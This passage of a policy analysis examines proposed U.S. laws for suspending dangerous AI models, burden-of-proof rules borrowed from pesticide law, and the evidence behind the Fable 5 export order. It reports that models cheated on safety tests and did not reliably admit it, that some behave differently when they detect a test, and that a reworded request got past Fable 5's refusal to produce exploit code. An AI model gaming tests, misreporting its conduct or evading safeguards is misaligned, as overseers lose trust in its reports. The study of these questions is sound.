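Section 8 of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes this as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The danger must come from help with a weapon that is not otherwise publicly available, from attacks or crimes the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from the model escaping control. An outside reviewer who finds such a risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

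The procedure resembles the suspension of a pesticide. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too imminent to wait, the Secretary can issue the order first and give the developer that chance promptly afterwards. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer the information behind the order and bears the burden of justifying it.

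A provisional order expires after 45 days or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first. A final order requires a written finding by the Secretary, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed only on a new finding. These deadlines suit the pace of the AI industry better than FIFRA's.

Every order would also have to state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. The developer could apply for release at any time and would have to get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary could limit an order to particular users, purposes, channels or missing safeguards. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also apply to altered versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, which would settle much of the uncertainty about what a withdrawal covers. It would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acts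 with it, but could do little to stop others from running downloaded copies.

Court review is the bill's weak point. Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, so a Secretary could avoid review by letting the provisional order lapse. The 18-day shutdown of Fable 5 would have fitted within the period of a provisional order.

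The bill also tries to prevent a repeat of the June order. Its exclusivity clause makes Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But Commerce gave a different ground in June, that foreign military intelligence services might use the models. An official who could not meet the catastrophic-risk threshold could send the same letter again and argue that the clause did not apply. To close that gap, Congress would have to extend the clause to national-security restrictions on access to a deployed model, whatever reason officials give.

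The bill also uses the word "registration", but only for a yearly filing in which large developers would state who they are and who owns them, and pay a fee. Operating without registering would carry a $10,000 daily penalty. Developers would not have to show that a model is safe, so registration would not create an approval that could later be withdrawn.

*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act in September and hoped to add rules on keeping models contained. An updated version of the bill appeared in November. According to Bureau of AI, it adds an Office of AI Security, civil penalties for near misses, wider incident reporting and a federal floor for state laws.

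### The Senate draft and the SAFE AI Act

The Senate has been negotiating mostly in private. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, described a draft by Republican Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft would require developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. That power might not extend to models already in use. The negotiators were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

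*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week. No bill text was public four days later. On 7 October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published six principles of her own in *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026).

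Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the newest proposal, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", with oversight and due process. Beyer said the three were still seeking advice on the text.

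| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Senate draft | SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | Model judged unsafe | "Serious and immediate danger" |
| Who decides | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Commerce | The government; details under negotiation | The government; no agency named in the announcement |
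| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful | None reported | Civil penalties, amount not announced |
| Review | Reconsideration, then the D.C. Circuit within 60 days | Hearing, then the federal trial court in Washington, then the D.C. Circuit | Federal court | "Due process", not yet detailed |
| Latest status | H.R. 9917, introduced 23 July | H.R. 9925, introduced 23 July; updated in November | No public text by mid-September | Outline, 19 November; bill text to follow |

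### Whether Congress should pass a statute

Three days after the June order, Rozenshtein argued that Congress must provide meaningful standards and a defined process if Washington means to treat advanced models as national-security assets it can switch on and off. He still found the order's legal basis plausible.

Dario Amodei had called for a power of this kind days before his company, Anthropic, received the letter. He wanted the government to be able to block or deter the deployment of a model that outside assessors found to pose unacceptable risks, with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He has an obvious interest, since Anthropic was already in dispute with the Pentagon and a compulsory review that it can afford might burden smaller rivals more. But the government could also use this power against Anthropic's own models, which makes his argument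 harder to dismiss as self-serving.

Some supporters care more about binding developers than protecting them. On 16 September, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for compulsory government standards and independent audits, arguing that voluntary promises go only as far as companies allow. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

In the same letter, the groups feared that Congress would replace strong state laws with weaker national ones, which is a reason to be wary of a federal law. The Senate draft would override state AI laws. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. It would not clearly forbid a state shutdown power, but California would struggle to use one well without the audits and reports it needs to decide when to act.

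Fixed thresholds are another problem. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its new Under Secretary for AI Security could raise that number by rule, but the bill's summary does not mention a power to lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, those models would fall outside the act until Congress amended it. The Kill Switch Act would handle this better because officials would have to update its definitions every year.

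A statute also makes an abusive order easier to defend. The export letter's weak legal basis gave Commerce a reason to settle quickly. A future Secretary with clear authority to suspend a model for 45 days without court review might feel less pressure to settle. This is a serious objection to Section 8 as drafted but a weaker one to legislation in general, because Commerce already has a tool with no expiry date and no hearing, and has shown it will use it. If a law left that tool in place, officials in a hurry would probably choose it over a procedure with deadlines.

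## Who must prove what, and how convincingly

The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary of Commerce to justify any order suspending an AI model. Under pesticide law, by contrast, once EPA has presented a case against a product, the registrant must convince the agency that the product should stay on sale. The difference matters most when the evidence is incomplete, as it nearly always is when a government first hears of a danger.

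The phrase "burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for the issue to be considered. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the side that carries it loses if the decision-maker remains unconvinced. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. Most American civil cases use a "preponderance of the evidence", which means more likely than not. "Clear and convincing evidence" is stricter.

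One of the claims in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) depended entirely on who had the burden of persuasion. Michael Santoro hurt his back and neck at work, was diagnosed with nerve cancer within a few months, and died soon afterwards. His widow claimed compensation, and the judge found each side's evidence equally strong. Under a Labor Department rule, claimants won ties, so the judge awarded her benefits. The Supreme Court struck down the rule by six votes to three, so she lost on the same evidence.

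### How pesticide law divides the burdens

In cancellation hearings, 40 CFR 164.80, reproduced in eCFR's *The Hearings*, puts the burden of production on whoever wants to end the registration, usually EPA's staff. Whoever defends the registration has the burden of persuasion on every issue. If EPA's staff fail to appear, the judge still has to hear the registrant's evidence, so the registrant does not win by default. The Code of Federal Regulations divides the burdens the same way for suspension hearings. Neither rule specifies a standard of proof, so "more likely than not" presumably applies.

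The government bore the burden of proof on pesticides until Congress changed the law in 1964. Before then, a manufacturer whose pesticide failed the legal requirements could insist on registration "under protest", and the Secretary of Agriculture had to grant it even if he was convinced that the product was useless and dangerous to human life. He could act only once the product was on the market, and then had to prove that it broke the law. Congresswoman Sullivan, who supported the bill, argued that great damage could occur while the government assembled the data it needed to remove a product.

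Officials were slow to use their stronger position. In 1969 a House committee, which the D.C. Circuit later quoted, criticised them for failing to cancel suspect products. Some had apparently believed they needed evidence of a hazard, when it was enough that a product's safety was not adequately assured.

### Heptachlor and chlordane: how much proof of cancer

Velsicol Chemical was the only manufacturer of the insecticides heptachlor and chlordane. Farmers put about seven million pounds of them on cornfields in 1975, mostly against a caterpillar called the black cutworm, and householders used chlordane on lawns and gardens. In November 1974, EPA issued a notice of intent to cancel. In July 1975, it announced that it would also suspend most uses, citing new evidence that the chemicals might cause cancer. Velsicol asked for a hearing, and the case went to Herbert Perlman, the judge who had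 recommended suspending aldrin and dieldrin the year before.

EPA relied on five studies of mice and one of rats. Five of its witnesses and five of Velsicol's consultants agreed that the treated animals had developed cell changes indicating malignancy. The dispute was over whether to call this cancer. Two of Velsicol's witnesses would call it cancer only if a tumour invaded the surrounding tissue or spread elsewhere in the body. Most of the other pathologists would diagnose it by examining cells under a microscope.

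On 12 December Perlman recommended against suspension. He was "hesitantly unwilling" to find that the two chemicals were "conclusively carcinogens" in laboratory animals, though he accepted that the Administrator could reach that finding on the same evidence. Twelve days later the Administrator suspended most uses and gave corn growers until August 1976 to change their methods. He adopted Perlman's findings of fact but ruled that the judge had applied the wrong test, since EPA needed to show only that the chemicals probably caused cancer in animals. The Administrator also thought the evidence proved that they did, so Perlman's mistake about the test may not have changed the result.

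Velsicol and the Department of Agriculture challenged the order, and the D.C. Circuit upheld nearly all of it in 1976. Judge Leventhal, writing for the court, applied the "substantial likelihood" test from the aldrin case and held that it required less than proof by the weight of the evidence. A stricter test would have defeated the purpose of suspension, which is to protect people while the parties assemble the full record.

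Velsicol also argued that because suspension was such a drastic step, the burden of persuasion should shift to EPA. The court disagreed, so EPA did not have to prove the products unsafe. When Velsicol asked for a rehearing, the court explained further that people face the same risks from a pesticide during a suspension case as during a cancellation case, that the manufacturer has or should have the safety information, and that Congress had made clear in 1964 that the public should not bear the risk of uncertainty.

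The burden of proof had the most effect where the evidence was thin. EPA had shown that the chemicals reached people through food, and had found residues in the body fat of more than 90 percent of the Americans it sampled. But it had no comparable cancer studies of inhaling chlordane or absorbing it through the skin, as people treating their lawns would. The court held that once EPA had shown a hazard by one route and found the chemical in human tissue, Velsicol had to rebut the inference that other routes were dangerous too. Velsicol offered no theory of why they might be safe.

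For a number of smaller crops, nobody produced enough evidence of the pesticides' benefits. The court allowed EPA to suspend those uses on the general evidence of hazard, because there was nothing to weigh against it.

### Getting a product back after a final order

Once EPA has issued a final order cancelling or suspending a use, anyone who wants to restore that use bears both burdens. eCFR's *Rules of Practice for Applications Under Sections 3 and 18* (1975), known as Subpart D, treats an application to restore a use as a request to reconsider the order. The applicant needs substantial new evidence, which Louisiana lacked when it asked to spray DDT. EPA must not have had this evidence when it made its decision, and the parties to the original case must have been unable to find it through reasonable effort. Otherwise, EPA can refuse without a hearing.

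If the evidence passes, EPA must hold a public hearing and announce beforehand when it will begin and end and when to expect a decision. The applicant presents first and must persuade the agency to change the order. EPA can skip the hearing only in an emergency, when there is no time to hold one and using the pesticide is the only feasible way to prevent an unacceptable risk to human health or wildlife.

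This part of pesticide law would transfer to AI fairly easily, because by the time of a final order the government has already made its case, and the developer knows best what it has changed since. Subpart D would need one adjustment, because a cancelled pesticide stays the same chemical, whereas a developer can retrain a model or add a new classifier within weeks. A modified model should automatically count as new evidence, and the developer should then have to show that the fault is gone. The reasonable-effort requirement is worth keeping, because it would stop a developer from holding back test results at the first hearing and using them later to reopen the case.

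Under EU law, the European Commission can also reopen fine proceedings against a provider if it closed them based on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. A developer that wins a case should expect that the regulator could reopen it, since people keep finding new ways to misuse a model after its release.

### Whether an AI developer should carry the burden of persuasion

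The strongest reason to put the burden of proof on the developer, as pesticide law does, is that the developer holds most of the evidence. But according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the evidence behind the June order came from Amazon, and officials described it only verbally. This weakens the argument, because a developer cannot rebut evidence it has not seen.

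A developer's control of the evidence is a better reason to make it hand that evidence over than to make it lose every close case. A regulator with the European Commission's powers could demand a model's weights and run its own tests. If the developer refused access or deleted records, a statute could let the decision-maker assume that the missing evidence was unfavourable to the developer. With both powers in place, the developer would have much less of an advantage over the regulator.

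The developer also profits from the model, which is a good reason to make it pay for tests and for harm, but resolving doubts against it can lead to a mistaken withdrawal that hurts its customers as well. Velsicol had little reason to defend uses on small crops, and the D.C. Circuit suggested that this might explain the missing evidence. An AI company would likewise defend the uses that earn it the most. If a clinic relied on the model for something unusual, that use might go unmentioned at the hearing unless the clinic could submit evidence itself.

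The comparison with pesticides is weakest on licensing. A pesticide maker has asked for permission to sell, so it seems natural that it should have to keep justifying that permission, but American AI developers have not asked for permission. When Congress wrote the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs formal hearings before federal agencies, a Senate committee explained that agencies may not presume a business's conduct unlawful. The only exception it gave was that a licence applicant may have to make an initial case.

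Pesticide makers did not fully consent to this arrangement, though. DDT had been on sale for nearly twenty years when Congress moved the burden of proof to manufacturers in 1964, so makers that had registered it under the old rules became subject to the new ones. Congress could also shift the burden to developers of AI models already in use, whether or not those models are licensed.

An agency probably could not put the burden of persuasion on an AI developer without a statute that allows it. In the heptachlor case, the D.C. Circuit gave two grounds for putting that burden on Velsicol. The first was that the Administrative Procedure Act requires the side seeking an order only to produce evidence, which would have left agencies free to put the burden of persuasion on the other side. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reading in 1994, holding that the side seeking the order must persuade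 unless a statute provides otherwise. An earlier ruling had set the standard at more likely than not. The D.C. Circuit's second ground was that the pesticide act does provide otherwise, and the Supreme Court did not address it. Congress should state the burden in the text of any AI statute, because the pesticide rule depends partly on committee reports that a court today might give less weight.

Commerce avoided the problem in June by using export law. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The presumption of denial put a heavier burden on Anthropic than Velsicol had carried, and Commerce did not have to present a case at a hearing first.

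### What a developer can reasonably prove

No set of tests can prove that a general-purpose model is safe, because people can ask it anything, in any wording, and testers can try only some of the possibilities. Anthropic says that nobody testing Fable 5 before its launch found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. It still expects somebody to find one eventually, and suspects that no company can yet prevent every narrower bypass. If that is right, requiring companies to prove that their models have no jailbreaks would in effect ban general-purpose models.

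U.S. pesticide law allows reasonable risks, so registrants do not have to prove that a product is safe in every respect. EPA must identify a specific hazard before the registrant has to respond. Velsicol, for example, had to answer a charge about cancer and could examine the studies behind it. In an AI case, officials might charge that a particular technique gets the model to write working attacks on hospital software. The developer could then run tests to show that its safeguards now stop the technique, or that older models give the same help.

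Opponents of putting the burden of proof on developers also fear that a company could get a rival's product withdrawn with an accusation alone. Herrera and Nolan trace the June order to a call from Amazon. Amazon had little to gain from a shutdown because it invests in Anthropic and sells its models, but the next caller could be a direct competitor.

The burden of production protects against this. EPA had to present its animal studies before Velsicol had to respond. An AI statute could require officials to submit evidence that an outside expert could check, and a company that reports a danger to disclose its commercial interests.

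The most defensible approach for AI is probably to keep the overall burden of persuasion on the government and shift it to the developer on particular points. For example, once officials have demonstrated a bypass, the developer should have to show that its repair works. The D.C. Circuit did something similar with inhaled chlordane. Under this approach, users would not lose a model merely because its developer could not prove a general claim about safety.

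### How likely the danger must be

How much evidence a government should demand before withdrawing a model depends on whether withdrawing it by mistake would do more harm than leaving it in use by mistake.

Let *p* be the probability that the model is too dangerous to stay in use. Let *W* be the cost of withdrawing it if it is in fact acceptable, such as lost work and revenue. Let *R* be the cost of leaving it in use if it is in fact dangerous. Withdrawing the model has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*, because the withdrawal is a mistake only if the model is acceptable. Leaving it in use has an expected cost of *p* × *R*. The government should withdraw the model when leaving it would cost more, which happens when

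*p* > *W* / (*W* + *R*).

The figures below are invented and could be in any unit of cost. A short suspension has a lower *W* because customers lose only a few weeks' use, and a lower *R* because it counts only the harm that could occur in those weeks.

| | Permanent ban | Short suspension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of a wrong withdrawal (*W*) | 60 | 4 |
| Cost of wrongly leaving the model up (*R*) | 140 | 36 |
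| Withdraw if the probability of danger exceeds | 60 / 200 = 30% | 4 / 40 = 10% |
| Expected cost of withdrawing, at a 20% probability | 0.8 × 60 = 48 | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 |
| Expected cost of leaving it up, at a 20% probability | 0.2 × 140 = 28 | 0.2 × 36 = 7.2 |

With these figures, a 20 percent chance of danger justifies a suspension but not a ban. The government can suspend the model, test it, and then ban it if the probability rises above 30 percent or restore it if the probability falls below 10 percent. Between those thresholds, extending the suspension is the better choice, though the losses from it grow with time. If customers began to leave for good and *W* tripled to 12 while *R* stayed at 36, the threshold for suspension would rise from 10 to 25 percent, and a model with a 20 percent chance of danger should be restored.

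"More likely than not" is the right standard only if withdrawing an acceptable model and leaving a dangerous one deployed do equal harm. If leaving the dangerous one deployed would do more harm, the threshold for withdrawal falls below 50 percent, whoever carries the burden of proof. Requiring the government to show a more than 30 percent chance that a model is dangerous has nearly the same effect as requiring the developer to show at least a 70 percent chance that it is acceptable. Much of the argument over who should carry the burden is therefore about the standard. The burden still matters when there is little evidence either way, as with inhaled chlordane, because nobody can then estimate the probability of danger with much confidence, and the side with the burden loses.

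The rule is easy to abuse, because an official who imagines a terrible enough attack can push the threshold close to zero. If *W* is 60 and the official puts *R* at 5,940, a 1 percent chance is enough for a permanent ban. A developer can raise the threshold by exaggerating its customers' losses, much as Shell did with crop losses in the aldrin case. Both sides should therefore have to support their loss estimates with evidence, as well as their claims about danger.

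*R* should also count only the harm that a withdrawal would prevent. If Anthropic was right that other public models could find the same flaws as the jailbroken Fable 5, attackers could have switched models and a shutdown would have prevented little harm. In the invented suspension, cutting *R* from 36 to 4 raises the threshold from 10 to 50 percent. For an open-weight model, *R* shrinks further once copies have spread, because the people most likely to misuse the model can keep their copies.

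### Three legal tests compared

The pesticide act and the EU's rules use different phrases for evidence strong enough to act on before anyone is certain, and none of the phrases sets a numerical threshold.

| Test | What officials must find | How likely it must be | Whether they must count the cost of a wrong order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Imminent hazard" (pesticide suspension) | Unreasonable harm while the cancellation case runs | A "substantial likelihood" | Yes, by weighing the benefits of use |
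| "Prima facie" (EU interim measures) | A breach of the AI Act, with an urgent risk of serious damage | Enough evidence of a breach to need an answer; no level for the damage | Not expressly |
| "Serious and substantiated concern" (EU requests to reduce a risk) | A systemic risk, after an evaluation | Not specified | Only through "necessary and appropriate" |

"Imminent hazard" comes closest to the decision rule because it covers the probability of harm, its seriousness and the value of the product, and limits the question to a fixed period. Its weakness is the phrase "substantial likelihood", which suits a long and expensive suspension better than a brief one. In the invented example, any chance of harm above one in ten justifies a short pause, but few officials would call a one-in-ten chance substantial. A statute for AI could set a lower bar for an order that expires within days and raise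 it for each renewal.

A prima facie finding amounts to a burden of production, so it is reasonable for a first order lasting days but much too weak for one with no end date. It also concerns the wrong fact, since a provider may clearly have broken a documentation rule while its model is probably harmless. The Commission must also find an urgent risk, but the Regulation does not specify how probable the damage has to be, which is the probability that matters most to users.

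The "serious and substantiated concern" test at least prevents the Commission from acting on a rumour, because the concern has to come from its own evaluation. But the test does not apply to requests for a withdrawal, which only have to meet the vaguer one. A mistaken withdrawal usually does far more harm than an unnecessary safeguard, so the decision rule would normally require stronger evidence for a withdrawal. The Commission could correct this without new legislation by announcing that it will request a withdrawal only after an evaluation, and only if its estimate of the danger outweighs a published estimate of what users would lose.

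## What evidence can justify withdrawing a model

EPA judges the danger of a pesticide mainly from animal studies that the manufacturer commissions. In a typical study, a laboratory gives groups of rats or mice different doses, keeps one group undosed, and looks for the highest dose that does no harm. EPA then compares that dose with the amount people absorb. For the weedkiller DCPA, EPA wanted a 100-fold margin between the two, to allow for people being more sensitive than rats and some people being more sensitive than others.

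If the evidence on a registered product is insufficient, EPA can issue a data call-in, which orders the manufacturer to supply more studies. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, EPA can suspend the product without showing a hazard. Even so, DCPA's manufacturer delivered the crucial thyroid study more than six years late.

### The laboratory that invented its results

In the early 1970s, manufacturers sent much of their testing to Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories of Northbrook, Illinois, then one of the largest testing companies in the country. In 1976 Adrian Gross, a scientist at the Food and Drug Administration, found irregularities in its study of an arthritis drug, and inspectors then uncovered large-scale fraud. Staff had made up results and replaced dead animals without recording it. Some rats had rotted before anybody examined them. A federal jury convicted three former company officials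 in 1983.

The EPA had to recheck hundreds of studies supporting pesticides already on sale, and it rejected most of those studies. Most of the pesticides stayed on the market while their manufacturers repeated the studies.

The EPA responded with rules on good laboratory practice. A laboratory must have a quality-assurance unit separate from the people running the study, keep the raw data for as long as the product stays registered, and let inspectors in. The EPA will not rely on a study from a laboratory that refuses inspection. No American rule requires the same of AI developers when they test their own models.

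### Capability tests and the product on sale

A capability test measures what a model can do at its best, so testers usually switch its safeguards off. The UK government's AI Security Institute did this with three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

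Twelve successes in a row in a cyber simulation are strong evidence of ability, since a model that succeeded only three times in four would manage that about 3 percent of the time. But the simulation had no security team watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The safeguards were also off, so the test is weak evidence of what a customer can get from the public service, as the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its summary. A regulator could use the result to show the risk if the safeguards failed or somebody stole the weights. To withdraw the hosted product, it would also need evidence that people can get past the safeguards. For an open-weight model, the same result would be close to what users can get, since anybody can remove the safeguards.

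Smaller differences between test results can easily be luck. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, completed another of the institute's simulated attacks in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of the preview did so in 6 of 10. Two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much by chance about a quarter of the time.

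Every model that the AI Security Institute checked for cheating had tried it, for example by exploiting a weakness in the test environment. The Decoder reports that the rate in cybersecurity tests ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4 (475 runs). A model may therefore pass a test by finding a shortcut. Models did not reliably admit to cheating when the institute asked, so an agency needs the full log of each run as well as the score.

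### Models that recognise a test

AI models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect sorting, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three closed-model companies scored highest in its family.

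A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, sometimes behave differently when they detect a test. Some aim to pass it, while others help with harmful requests more readily because nothing real seems to be at stake. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study from the same year in which reasoning models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

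*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model said it was being tested often enough to make the results unreliable. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators looking for deception now need to examine a model's internals as well as its answers.

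In a withdrawal case, a good test result is weaker evidence than a bad one, because a model can hide an ability but cannot break into a network without having it, provided the testers have ruled out cheating. Bad behaviour in a test is harder to interpret than a demonstrated ability, because the model may have treated the exercise as a game. An agency deciding whether a fault is gone should therefore also look at how the model behaves with real customers.

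### Safeguard tests, incidents and company records

Safeguard tests check whether people can get forbidden help from the product as sold. One success proves that a gap exists, but testers who fail for thousands of hours show only that they did not find one. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can resist every hostile prompt. This result supports Anthropic's argument against withdrawing a model merely because someone has found a narrow jailbreak. The agency has to show what the jailbreak gives an attacker and how hard it is to use.

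An incident report can show that a danger is real, but its weight as evidence depends on the circumstances. The AI Security Institute described a test in which models took unauthorised actions on the open internet and accessed GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The institute had allowed internet access on purpose and had switched off the developers' classifiers, and it saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. It is also hard to estimate from incidents how often harm occurs unless the developer discloses how many people use the model in the same way. Waiting for an incident also means that somebody may be harmed before the model is withdrawn.

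Usage monitoring can show what happens in ordinary use, including how many customers tried a known technique and what they received. It will miss techniques that the developer's systems do not recognise, and an attacker who spreads the work over several accounts may look like several harmless customers. Developers also delete the records, after 30 days for Fable 5, so an agency that opens a case needs the power to make the developer preserve the relevant records immediately.

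A developer's internal records carry the most weight when they go against its interest. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed that its preliminary tests "cannot rule out" its own Critical level for hacking, at which a model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. That disclosure would support an urgent investigation, but it does not show that the model has reached the Critical level. Outsiders need to repeat favourable internal results because test results can be falsified, as Industrial Bio-Test's were.

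### What the evidence against Fable 5 showed

The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed a report by Amazon researchers. Moussouris writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appears to be the only outside expert to have read it. By her account, the researchers gave three Anthropic models open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but repaired it when the researchers reworded the request. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

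Anthropic's account differs in emphasis, but the company accepts that the method got past Fable 5's safeguards and that the model identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Security teams use such demonstrations, called proofs of concept, to understand a flaw and check a repair, but attackers can also build on them. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the demonstrations were the main worry (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

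Officials described something much worse, telling Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks as saying that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Testers could largely settle this by taking tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models cannot, and checking whether Fable 5 completes them when someone uses the workaround. Anthropic says that the workaround exposed no such abilities, but neither its post nor the officials' statements describe this experiment.

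Anthropic gave the tasks in the report to weaker models and found that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration. This is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because the same technique might have produced more if Amazon's researchers had tried it on harder code. Anthropic had an interest in the result, though anyone with the report and access to the other models could repeat the test.

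Anthropic says its new classifier blocks over 99 percent of attempts, but that figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. Even with that technique, if each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a customer with 99 blocked requests ought to attract attention. Anthropic adds that what gets through may lack the detail an attacker needs.

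Resilient Cyber writes that government testers at CAISI independently verified this figure. Anthropic's post claims only that the testers found the safeguards extraordinarily strong. *CAISI Letter* (2026), sent by Senator Budd's office four days before Anthropic's post, raised reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its test results. The public therefore learned the testers' opinion from Anthropic.

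Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter against the controls that nearly 150 of them eventually signed. They wrote that models of this class are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The signatories use competing models every day, so their opinion of those models deserves weight. Moussouris signed too, but her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report, so the letter adds little to her account of what the researchers found. On the other side, AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if the safeguards were easy to bypass, Fable 5 could pose a foreseeable national security risk large enough to prompt government intervention.

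On the public evidence, Amazon found a real gap in the safeguards, and nobody has shown that the gap gave attackers an ability they lacked. That would have justified an order to repair the gap quickly and retest the safeguards, but hardly a ban on both models. This conclusion is provisional because nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic or an expert it approached.

### Dangerous compared with what

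The two sides were also measuring different things. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government. That standard depends on a model's abilities, regardless of its safeguards. Anthropic was comparing what Amazon had extracted from the product with what people could already get elsewhere. Both claims could be true, since Fable 5 contains a model with exceptional abilities and the bypass may have released none of them.

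A regulator has to choose whether to consider all the danger a model poses or only the danger it adds to that of other available models. If it considers all the danger, it can act before an attacker finds a serious bypass, but it may take away a useful product without making anyone safer. If it counts only added danger, it avoids pointless withdrawal orders, but five equally dangerous models could all stay on sale because each developer could argue that withdrawing its model alone would achieve little.

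Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, seems to have seen this problem. Fortune (2026) reports that when he told the Treasury Secretary about the jailbreak, he stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives some evidence that the danger was shared, reporting that the AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5 about as capable of cyberattacks as Mythos Preview. That comparison does not cover Mythos 5, which came later.

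One option is to compare a hosted model only with tools the government could not also withdraw. Downloaded open-weight models and public hacking tools will remain available whatever it orders, so the hosted model's danger is how much it adds to the danger they already pose. Rival hosted models should not count in this baseline, because the same order could cover them. This works only if the agency then examines the rivals and treats similar cases the same way.

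This baseline rises over time. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on cyber tests by less than the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025, though it warned that this did not predict whether they would match the latest jumps. An order against a hosted model may therefore stop being justified within a year, and the agency should repeat the comparison before renewing the order.

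### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

In early July Anthropic published a draft of the severity scale it was developing with other companies. The scale rates jailbreaks that help with hacking from 0 (for information only) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score four criteria and add up the points. The total sets a minimum level, which they can raise but not lower. If the first criterion scores zero, they stop and rate the jailbreak 0.

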